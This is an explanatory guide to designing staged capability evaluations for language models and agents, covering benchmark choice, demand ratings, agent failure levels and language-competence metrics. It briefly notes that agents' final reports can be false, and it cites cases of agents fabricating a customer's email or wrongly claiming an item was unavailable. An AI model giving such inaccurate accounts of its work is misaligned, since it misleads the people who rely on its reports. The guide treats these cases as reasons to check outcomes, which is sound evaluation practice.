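# How to structure capability evaluations of large language models, from language ability to agent tasks

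## What it means to evaluate a model in stages

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For a large language model, it consists of a set of tasks, a method for presenting them to the model, and a rule for scoring its responses. One task may be answering a multiple-choice chemistry question, and another may be fixing a bug in a large codebase. Evaluating a model in stages means running these tests in order, usually starting with language ability, then moving to single questions, and then to long tasks in which the model uses tools. The evaluator uses the early results to decide whether to run the later tests or to explain the later results.

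A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people run to compare models, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. "Capability" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), separates capability evaluations, which measure performance on tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model that could write a convincing phishing email but refuses to do so has the capability but lacks the propensity. Since a clumsy prompt can hide an ability, a low score may reflect the prompt more than the model. Evaluators therefore have to make a fair attempt to draw the ability out, a step they call capability elicitation.

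### From base model to agent

Developers make a language model in two main steps. In the first, pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjust it to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may respond to an exam question with the answer or with more exam questions, since either can follow an exam question in real text.

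Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's answers. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 chips, at a rental price of roughly $2.75 million. The boundary between the two steps is blurry, because the team mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the middle phase of base training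 to prepare the model for post-training.

The distinction between the two steps matters for testing because a score applies to a model at a particular stage of development. A base model and the assistant built from it can perform very differently on the same questions. The gap has probably been growing because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

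An agent is a model that acts over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reacting to what they return. The model only produces text. Software called the harness gives it prompts, tools, memory and limits, carries out the actions that the text requests, and feeds the results back for the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score on an agent test therefore applies to the model and its harness together. Changing the harness can change the score.

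Evaluators also score agents differently from chatbots. They can score a chatbot on its answer, but they can't rely on an agent's closing message because it can be false. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, evaluators should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. They also keep the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, because the final state of the database doesn't show where a failure occurred.

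### The two-stage framework

Peng, Cheng and colleagues at National Taiwan University (2024) clearly set out the idea of confirming a model's basic abilities before trying it as an agent. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* sorts the tests available at the time into two stages, "core ability" and "agent". Core ability is what a model needs to generate good text, and the survey divides it into reasoning, societal impact and domain knowledge. Reasoning ranges from logic puzzles to questions about tables. Societal impact covers safety and truthfulness, and domain knowledge covers finance, law, psychology, medicine and education. The agent stage covers planning, using and creating tools, web tasks, database queries, and controlling robots, which the survey calls embodied action.

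The argument for this order is that core abilities are the foundation of complex behaviour, so an evaluator should establish them first and, "after confirming LLMs possess core ability", can put the model to work on real tasks. Read literally, this makes core ability sufficient for agent work, but the word "foundation" supports only the weaker claim that it is necessary. If an ability is necessary, a model that lacks it will fail the later task, and the evaluator can stop. A pass on the early test guarantees a pass on the later one only if the ability is sufficient.

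Peng and colleagues do not test either claim. They set no pass mark for the first stage, and they report no experiment that compares the same models' results across both stages. Their reasons for choosing these three core abilities also have little to do with agents. They write that models need reasoning to take part in discussions, safety to earn people's trust, and knowledge to help in many fields. Those are good reasons to want the abilities in a chatbot, but they don't show how much a weakness in, say, commonsense reasoning would hurt an agent that has to navigate a website.

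It also isn't obvious where the first stage ends. The survey places HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model can answer in one reply, in the agent stage because some researchers used it to check code for robots. It places InjecAgent, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent with tools, under core ability because the subject is security. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) counts planning and tool use among the core capabilities of the model itself, while the earlier survey treats them as things an agent does. "Core first, then agent" is a way of organising a literature, and it never had to work as a procedure for evaluating a model.

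The survey's performance results are out of date because they describe systems that developers replaced long ago. Examples include GPT-3, which scored 78% on a set of questions about statutes, and ChatGPT, which was unreliable on questions that require combining several documents. The survey's framework does not depend on these results.

Peng and colleagues treat safety as a core ability, and *Through the Lens of Core Competency* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already named it as one of a language model's four core competencies, alongside knowledge, reasoning and reliability. Yet many safety tests measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do. One asks the model to choose between braking for a pedestrian and accelerating, and a wrong answer is little evidence that the model is unable to pick the right one. Such tests are worth running, but they do not belong in a sequence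 meant to establish what a model can do. From here on, core ability means only the capabilities that a model needs to produce good text before anyone gives it tools or an environment.

### Four kinds of test

Two stages are too coarse to show where a model's abilities give out. Splitting each of them in half gives four kinds of test.

A language competence test checks whether a model can handle the forms and meanings of a language. A typical grammar item pairs "the keys are on the table" with "the keys is on the table" and checks which sentence the model rates as more probable. Even a base model can take this test, because it requires only the probabilities the model assigns to text. Researchers use the same probabilities to compute perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

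In a single-exchange test, the model answers in one reply or a short conversation, without tools. Peng and colleagues reproduce an item in which the model is told that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, and must then give Greg's colour. The expected answer is white. They label this item deduction, but concluding that one swan is white because another one is white is induction. The item they label induction, about a sheep that must fear wolves because all sheep do, is deduction. The mistake is harmless in a survey, but in a staged evaluation it would lead someone to work on the wrong skill.

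In a component test, the evaluator isolates one skill that agents need. For example, the model might receive a request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo and descriptions of several functions, and have to call the right function with the right city and date. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is a large collection of tool-calling problems. In other component tests, the model writes a plan and the evaluator grades only the plan. Some component tests take a single reply, as other kinds of test do, so the format doesn't show which kind a test is. The Oslo item is a component test because the model has to produce an action an agent would take.

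A whole-task test requires the agent to finish a complete job in an environment. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a real bug report from a Python project, along with the project's code. It has to fix the bug, and it passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. Anthropic reports that scores on this benchmark rose from 40% to over 80% within one year.

### Three reasons for an order

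There are three reasons for testing in stages, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. A test that suits one reason can be useless for another, yet people who recommend staged testing tend to give several reasons at once, as though they supported one another.

The reason Peng and colleagues have in mind is that the later ability depends on the earlier one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a component test of planning, uses the same rationale to justify testing plans directly, since execution is unlikely to succeed reliably without coherent goals, constraints and a strategy for using tools. This is plausible, and surely true in extreme cases, since a model that cannot parse an instruction will not carry it out.

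The reverse inference, from success on the parts to success on the whole task, is much less reliable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that competence in sub-skills does not reliably add up to success on the whole task, and that accurate single function calls do not predict success when the calls must build on one another. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can never recover from one, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), even though a component test would show 95% accuracy. Real agents do sometimes recover, and their errors are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. Consistent with this pattern, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities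 of LLMs*, studied fifteen models on simulated banking tasks and found that ordinary benchmark scores only partly predict how well a model carries out the separate operations of an agent.

Evaluating in stages can also save money, even without a theory of how abilities fit together. If a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one, an evaluator can use it to decide which models are worth the expense. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, estimated prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A graduate-level science question from the GPQA benchmark cost about $0.009, and a SWE-bench Verified task cost $1.19, some 130 times as much. Running all 500 tasks would cost nearly $600, not counting the work of setting up the software environments.

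A benchmark with a low price per item can still be expensive to run in full. By the same estimates, a full run of GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that call for web browsing and other tools, costs about $63. A full run of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 28,084 multiple-choice questions and no need for tools, costs about $169. Running all of MMLU to save money on GAIA would therefore cost more than running GAIA itself. Saving money requires a small number of questions that predict GAIA results well, which is the idea behind proxy benchmarks.

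The remaining reason to evaluate in stages is diagnosis, which means explaining a result. A model might fail a whole task because it misread the request, planned badly or made a malformed tool call, and a single pass-or-fail mark does not distinguish these causes. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) defends tests of isolated skills because they pinpoint weaknesses, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to measure the sub-components of an ability separately. Peng and colleagues also call for research into the causes of a model's answers, noting that a correct answer may reflect either the ability or a memory of similar questions.

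The need to diagnose failures is a reason to have several kinds of test, but it gives little support to running them in any particular order. An evaluator can wait until an agent fails, then run only the component tests that are relevant to its trajectory. Running all the component tests first needs to be justified by dependency or cost.

The test items that best predict performance on a task may not resemble the task. Song and colleagues searched 19 cheap benchmarks for the 100 items whose scores best predicted performance on SWE-bench Verified across 14 models. Although SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, 65 of the chosen items tested image understanding, many of them visual puzzles, and only 7 tested code generation. Their explanation is that nearly all the models could already write code well enough, so the coding items hardly separated them, whereas the visual items did.

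With so few models and tens of thousands of items to choose from, chance may partly explain which puzzles were selected. If the result holds, the visual puzzles are useful for reducing cost, because they help predict an expensive score for very little money. They don't meet the dependency criterion, since fixing a bug described in text doesn't require seeing a picture. They don't help with diagnosis either, because a developer who learned that a model was bad at visual puzzles wouldn't know how to improve its bug fixing. Code generation is the reverse case. Bug fixing depends on it, and a model that couldn't write a working function couldn't fix bugs, but among models that can all write one, a code generation test gives almost no indication of which will fix bugs best.

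## Stating the claim and listing the abilities it depends on

In a staged evaluation, the evaluator first writes down the claim that the results should support, then lists the abilities that the claim depends on. Choosing tests sensibly requires knowing what the results are for. For example, visual puzzles may help predict a bug-fixing score but not help improve it.

### Writing down the claim

Official guidance puts this step first. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists defining objectives and selecting benchmarks as the first of the guide's three parts. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record how they will use the measurements and which capability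 they mean to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose own guide builds on the NIST draft, adds that they should state what their definition leaves out. They should also note whether each benchmark measures the capability directly, is conceptually related to it, or only predicts the outcome of interest. For bug fixing, evaluators would record the visual puzzles as predictors.

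NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a later draft that covers AI systems of all kinds and also bases the assessment on an organisation's own objectives. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights explains the worry behind this approach, that an organisation can get very good at showing it completed an assessment without showing it assessed the right risk.

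A useful claim is one that the evaluation results could contradict. "This model is good at customer service" is too vague to test. Most usable claims are about which model to choose, whether a model is ready for a job, whether it has reached a safety threshold, or how its training is progressing, and each type needs a different test.

A company choosing between two models needs a comparison, such as "model A resolves more of our support tickets than model B for the same money". The absolute scores hardly matter, but the test has to separate the two models, which a saturated benchmark can't do because all the best models score near the top.

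Judging whether a model is ready for a job requires an absolute standard, and average accuracy is a poor one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, if both score 70%, one may fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different tasks on each run. A company can send the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it can't do the same for the second because it can't predict which tasks will fail. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models repeatedly and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. The standard also depends on supervision. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be fine as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but inadequate when nobody does.

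A claim that a model falls below a safety threshold is a claim that it cannot do something even when a skilled person tries to make it. A low score supports this claim, so a poor prompt makes the model look safer than it is. The International Network advises evaluators to score every model's outputs the same way, but accepts that prompts may need to differ between models when the aim is to find the most each can do.

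A developer tracking progress in training wants to know whether this week's version of a model is better than last week's. This requires a test that detects small changes in a weak model and uses little enough compute to run dozens of times. A hard agent benchmark, however realistic, is useless for this if every early version scores zero.

### Borrowing a list or deriving one from failures

Once the claim is stated, the quickest way to list the abilities it depends on is to borrow the headings of a survey. Together, the headings in the surveys by Peng, Zhuang, Yehudai and their respective colleagues range from domain knowledge to tool use, and they are useful for spotting omissions. But surveys classify existing tests, so they are likely to miss any ability that has no benchmark, and they usually classify a benchmark by what its designers say it measures.

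An evaluator can also watch agents fail and sort the failures. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, which their employer, Surge AI, built. The agent works in customer support and uses tools to search and change records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. Some tasks are simple lookups, such as counting the refunds in July 2025. In a harder one, the agent must work out why the parts in a customer's order are incompatible and suggest the cheapest fix. The agents had no limit on tool calls, and a language model graded the outcomes against detailed rubrics that people had written.

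In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro 27%, up from 4% for its predecessor. These scores are a year old and don't describe current models. The more lasting result is the list of five levels into which the team sorted the failures:

1. Tool use means calling the right function with the right inputs. In a search for customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID.
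2. Planning means breaking a task into steps. To list the buyers of a recalled motherboard, an agent must first look up the product's ID. Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium skipped that step and put the product's name in the ID field.
3. Adaptability means changing course when something doesn't work. A search for the brand "Vortex Labs" came back empty because the database spells it "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max reported that the shop didn't carry the cards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried searching by product name.
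4. Groundedness means sticking to the facts of the situation. Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the date as September 2025, but it searched for the previous month's orders in 2024.
5. Common-sense reasoning means drawing inferences that nobody has spelled out. GPT-5 read a message from a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, and failed to classify it as a return.

Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, and the strongest failed mostly at groundedness and common sense. The study doesn't show that agents have to master these levels of ability in order. Ritchie and colleagues caution that the abilities overlap, reinforce each other and develop in parallel, and that even the best models sometimes make basic tool errors. They leave counting the failures at each level to future work.

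Their own examples show how blurred the levels are. Entering "gold" as a customer ID counts as a tool-use failure, and entering a product's name as a product ID counts as a planning failure, yet the two mistakes look almost identical in a trajectory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once made up a customer's email address, which is a groundedness failure, and then recovered by searching with other details. The order of the levels may also be partly an artefact, because an agent that gets its first tool call wrong never reaches the point where common sense would matter. If weak models show few common-sense failures, that is not evidence that they have common sense.

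Even so, the hierarchy is a good source for a demand list because it includes things that agents have to do and chatbots don't. Its main gap is that it comes from one line of work. For instance, a bank's support desk will certainly have to deal with impostors, which a shop's may rarely encounter.

### Rating the demands of each task with ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They first rate how much of each ability a question requires, then place models on the same scales.

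Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities, such as understanding text, logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of broad fields. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single item are harder to get right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

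Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated the levels against human results, and one of their examples does not fit this rule. They suggest that the Sally–Anne task, which requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, may be level 4 for modelling other minds. Under the rule, only about one person in 1,000 should pass, but most children can do so by the age of five.

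GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written rubric for each scale with three example questions per level. This produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of 900 and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. All five had helped write the paper, so people who know the rubrics less well might agree less.

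To compute a model's ability on one scale, the team keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which in its basic form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand of the question, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the ability. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance. (The team calculates a from the area under the curve, which usually gives the same value.) Llama 3.1 405B comes out at 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

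The advantage of the ability score a over a percentage score is that it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of those questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its percentage would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

Rating models and questions on the same scales explains some results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2 and 1 respectively, while OlymMATH Hard questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

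The ratings also show how far a benchmark's label can mislead. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' demands on that scale have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They count it as specific if its demands on abilities it isn't supposed to test average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. For example, MedCalcBench's designers present it as a test of medical calculation, but it depends mainly on whether a model can find the right details in the text.

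The demand ratings predict success fairly well. For each of 15 models, the team trained a small statistical predictor that uses only a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher estimate than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell further behind on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the method's accuracy at about 88%. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for the GPT-4o predictor, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

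This evidence is hard to apply to agents because all of it comes from questions answered in one reply. ADeLe has no scale for calling tools or recovering from a failed action, and all 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before. An agent's demand list therefore has to combine ADeLe's scales for thinking with something like Ritchie and colleagues' levels for acting. Guo and colleagues also profiled thinking and acting separately in their banking study.

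### A demand list for a bank's customer agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers in its chat window. The claim might read: "The agent resolves at least 90% of card and fee requests with no employee checking each case, and it pays out a wrong amount in fewer than one case in 1,000." Mortgages, investment advice and phone calls are out of scope. The claim determines the size of the final test, because the bank would need about 3,000 cases with no wrong payments to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

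A customer who has lost a card abroad might ask the agent to block it, send a new one to her sister's address, and refund three cash-withdrawal fees. The agent has to confirm her identity, block the right one of her two cards, check the rules on refunds and addresses, add up the fees, pay the refund, and tell her what it has and hasn't done.

The bank should rate a sample of real requests like this one rather than the job description, because many requests will be simple balance queries and a few will be much harder. The levels below are illustrative judgements for the lost-card request, and they use ADeLe's scale for the abilities it covers. "Required" means the agent fails without the ability, "helpful" means the ability improves results but the agent can succeed without it, and "replaceable" means a tool can do the work instead.

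| Ability | Demand | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the customer's message | 2 | Required | Nothing else in the system can tell the agent what she wants |
| Finding the relevant facts in her records | 2 | Required | She has two cards and dozens of transactions |
| Applying the bank's rules | 3 | Required | The rules have exceptions, and several apply at once |
| Knowing when to hand over to an employee | 3 | Required | Nobody checks each case |
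| Calling tools correctly | No scale | Required | Only a tool can block a card or pay a refund |
| Putting the steps in order | No scale | Required | Requests arrive in combinations that no fixed script covers |
| Keeping track of what it has done | No scale | Required | It must not pay twice or report a change it never made |
| Recovering from a failed tool call | No scale | Helpful | It can pass the case to an employee |
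| Inferring what she hasn't said | 2 | Helpful | It can ask her |
| Arithmetic | 1 | Replaceable | A calculator can add the fees |
| Knowledge of the bank's policies | 3 | Replaceable | It can search the policy manual |

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses ADeLe's ratings, describes a demand profile as what a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly. That definition suits a model working alone, but for an agent, how each ability is marked also depends on the harness and the claim. If an employee approves every payment, knowing when to hand over is helpful rather than required. If the refund tool rejects any payment above the limit, the agent no longer has to apply that rule.

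A tool seldom replaces a whole ability, though. The calculator adds three fees correctly, but the agent still has to pick the right three. The Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation among agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The bank can reasonably skip a test of mental arithmetic, but it should still check every amount the agent pays out.

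### Checking that an ability is really required

The claim that a task requires the listed abilities is still only a hypothesis. A task requires an ability if models that lack it fail the task however strong their other abilities are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example in the preprint of the ADeLe paper. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because it is two levels short on the second ability, and its three spare levels on the third can't make up for that. If they could, the second ability would be helpful but not required.

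ADeLe's curves show success rates falling gradually as questions get harder, so a proper test also needs a cut-off. A model gets half the questions right at its ability level and some right slightly above it. The bank's hypothesis could be that models below level 2 in applying rules complete fewer than 5% of refund requests, whatever their other scores.

Testing many models and finding that an ability and the task score rise together doesn't show that the task requires the ability. Larger and better-trained models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two tests will correlate. Suppose ten large models pass both a chemistry exam and the bank's test, and ten small models fail both. The correlation is perfect, even though no bank customer needs chemistry. To settle whether the bank's test requires chemistry, the sample would need a model that is bad at chemistry and good at everything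 else, and it doesn't contain one.

As evidence of dependency, the five-level hierarchy has the same weakness, because the strong and weak models in that study differ in far more than their tool use. The ability tags on the questions chosen in PACE also have this weakness, since they show what kind of question predicts a score but not what the task needs.

Correlation can also miss a real prerequisite. If every model tested understands customers' messages perfectly, comprehension scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything, even though an agent that couldn't understand the messages would fail every request.

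Comparing questions within a single model, as ADeLe does, removes the differences between models. The demands are still correlated, since questions that call for more abstraction also tend to call for more logic. Zhou and colleagues argue that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would barely change, but that a fall to 1 would lower the score sharply. That is the right form for a claim about prerequisites, but they inferred it from the profiles rather than lowering the ability and running the test again.

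Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. The bank can write two versions of the same refund request, one that falls under the ordinary rule and one that needs an exception, and compare the results. It can also give the agent the correct rule and see whether its failures disappear. If they do, the agent was failing because it had trouble finding or applying the rule, though a different model might have worked around that difficulty.

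It is much easier to disprove a prerequisite than to prove one. A single model that reliably does the task without the ability is enough to disprove it. Failing to find such a model is only weak evidence that the ability is required, because few models are weak in one ability and strong in all others. If a model that is poor at mental arithmetic keeps paying the right refunds by using a calculator, the bank can remove mental arithmetic from its list of early tests.

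## Testing command of language

The bank's list of required abilities began with understanding the customer's message, which an agent can't do without a command of the language she writes in. Language competence tests check for this with little computation, mostly by using the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of a language right. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the closer noun "bedroom" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep". Functional competence means using language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language,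 such as reasoning, knowing facts, following a situation as it unfolds and understanding other people.

The case for separating command of language from reasoning comes from neuroscience. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read code. Some people with global aphasia, the loss of nearly all language after a brain injury, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. This evidence from people doesn't settle whether the two abilities are separate inside a language model, which is the subject of *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025).

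A model can be fluent without much functional competence because pre-training only rewards predicting the next token. Almost every sentence gives practice in grammar, while any particular fact or inference comes up rarely. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models recognised this construction as good English, but when told that the syntax had improved, they had trouble inferring that the semantics had too.

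Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the paper's account of their weaknesses is out of date. But the distinction still limits what a grammar test can show, because the bank's agent could write flawless English and still refund the wrong fee.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The most basic test of a language model is to give it a text from outside its training data and measure how well it predicts each piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer does the cutting. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the probability of the whole text:

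P(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁)

For a long text this number is absurdly small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Cross-entropy loss is the average per token, with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were picking at random from 16 equally likely tokens.

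Bits per byte starts from the same sum but divides it by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store text. With N tokens and B bytes,

bits per byte = (N/B) × loss / ln 2

The sentence "The keys are lost." is 18 bytes long. Suppose two models with different tokenizers give its tokens the invented probabilities below. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, because 2³ = 8, so model A's five tokens take 3 + 8 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 20 bits.

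| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and their probabilities | The (1/8), keys (1/256), are (1/4), lost (1/64), full stop (1/2) | Th (1/8), e (1/2), key (1/128), s (1/4), are (1/4), lo (1/32), st (1/8), full stop (1/2) |
| Number of tokens | 5 | 8 |
| Total bits | 20 | 24 |
| Loss | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 8 |
| Bits per byte | 1.11 | 1.33 |

A predicts the sentence 16 times better than B, giving it a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in 17 million for B. B still has the lower loss and perplexity because its tokenizer produces extra tokens that are easy to guess, such as the "e" after "Th", and these lower its average. Bits per byte ranks the models correctly because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. For this reason, *zip2zip* (2025) calls token-level perplexity unsuitable for comparisons across tokenizers. When two models share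 a tokenizer, all three measures rank them the same way.

Bits per byte can compare models on the same text, but it can't compare languages with each other, because in the usual encoding an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi character three. Results also depend on the choice of text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents that range from books to Reddit posts, whereas OpenAI's recent figures were measured on the company's own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

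Researchers often describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it isn't. They consider an untrained model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its score is

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A bigger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, models that had learned nothing scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The tokenizer had, in a sense, already learned something about the language, because its builders fill the vocabulary with strings that are common in real text. Bits per byte is therefore a fair comparison of two complete systems, tokenizer included, but it doesn't show how much each network learned in training.

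A good score on any of these measures also doesn't show that a model has learned grammar. In the example, "are" accounts for only 2 of model A's 20 bits. A model C that used A's tokenizer but couldn't distinguish singular from plural would give "are" and "is" a probability of 1/8 each. This would add one bit to its loss, but giving "lost" a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/64 would remove one, leaving A and C with the same loss.

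Schaeffer and Koyejo found something like this in real models when they compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Bits per byte on a set of grammatical sentences had a correlation of only 0.02 with accuracy on a grammar test built from those sentences. The versions were similar in size and training, so a more varied sample would probably show a stronger link. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the much broader proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models' overall progress.

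### Minimal pairs

To test grammar by itself, linguists use minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 1,000 English pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. One pair is "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". Linguists wrote a template for each pattern, and a program filled it with words from an annotated vocabulary.

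People say that the model "chooses" a sentence, but nobody asks it anything. The evaluator runs the two sentences through the model separately, and counts the pair as correct if

ln P(grammatical sentence) > ln P(ungrammatical sentence)

Random guessing would get 50% right. Because the two sentences share almost all their words, the difficulty of predicting those words mostly cancels out. Suppose model A gives "is" a probability of 1/64 after "The keys" and gives the other words the same probabilities as before. "The keys is lost." then takes 24 bits, compared with 20 for "The keys are lost.", so A passes. Model C has the same loss as A, but it gives both sentences the same probability, so it ties.

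The cancellation is imperfect when one sentence has more tokens than the other, since each extra token lowers the total. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, found that models made more mistakes when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one. A common correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (ln P(sentence) − ln P_freq(sentence)) / N

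P_freq is the probability the sentence would have if only the frequency of each token mattered. The correction keeps a model from losing points just because the right answer contains a rare word.

MultiBLiMP extends the method to 101 languages. It takes real sentences from treebanks, which are collections of texts in which linguists have marked the grammar. After checking that agreement is compulsory, its pipeline finds the subject and the verb and gives the verb the wrong number, person or gender. The check is needed because agreement is sometimes optional. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb and usually does, so a pair built on the English pattern would treat a grammatical sentence as an error. The dataset contains more than 128,000 pairs, all of which test agreement.

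Covering one language thoroughly takes more work. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 features of Romanian grammar with 493 handwritten pairs, each judged by at least 50 native speakers. The speakers picked the intended sentence 96% of the time. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs, which test only agreement, but 82% on the handwritten ones. RoGPT2, a Romanian model about a seventieth of its size, scored 95% and 90%. On the agreement scores alone, the two models would have seemed equally good at Romanian.

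Another multilingual set shows how the effect of model size depends on the language. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, built pairs in 33 languages around words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby. These are the accuracies of Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Parameters | English | Icelandic | Average of 33 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
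| 1 billion | 98.1% | 68.1% | 87.9% |
| 4 billion | 98.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| 12 billion | 98.1% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
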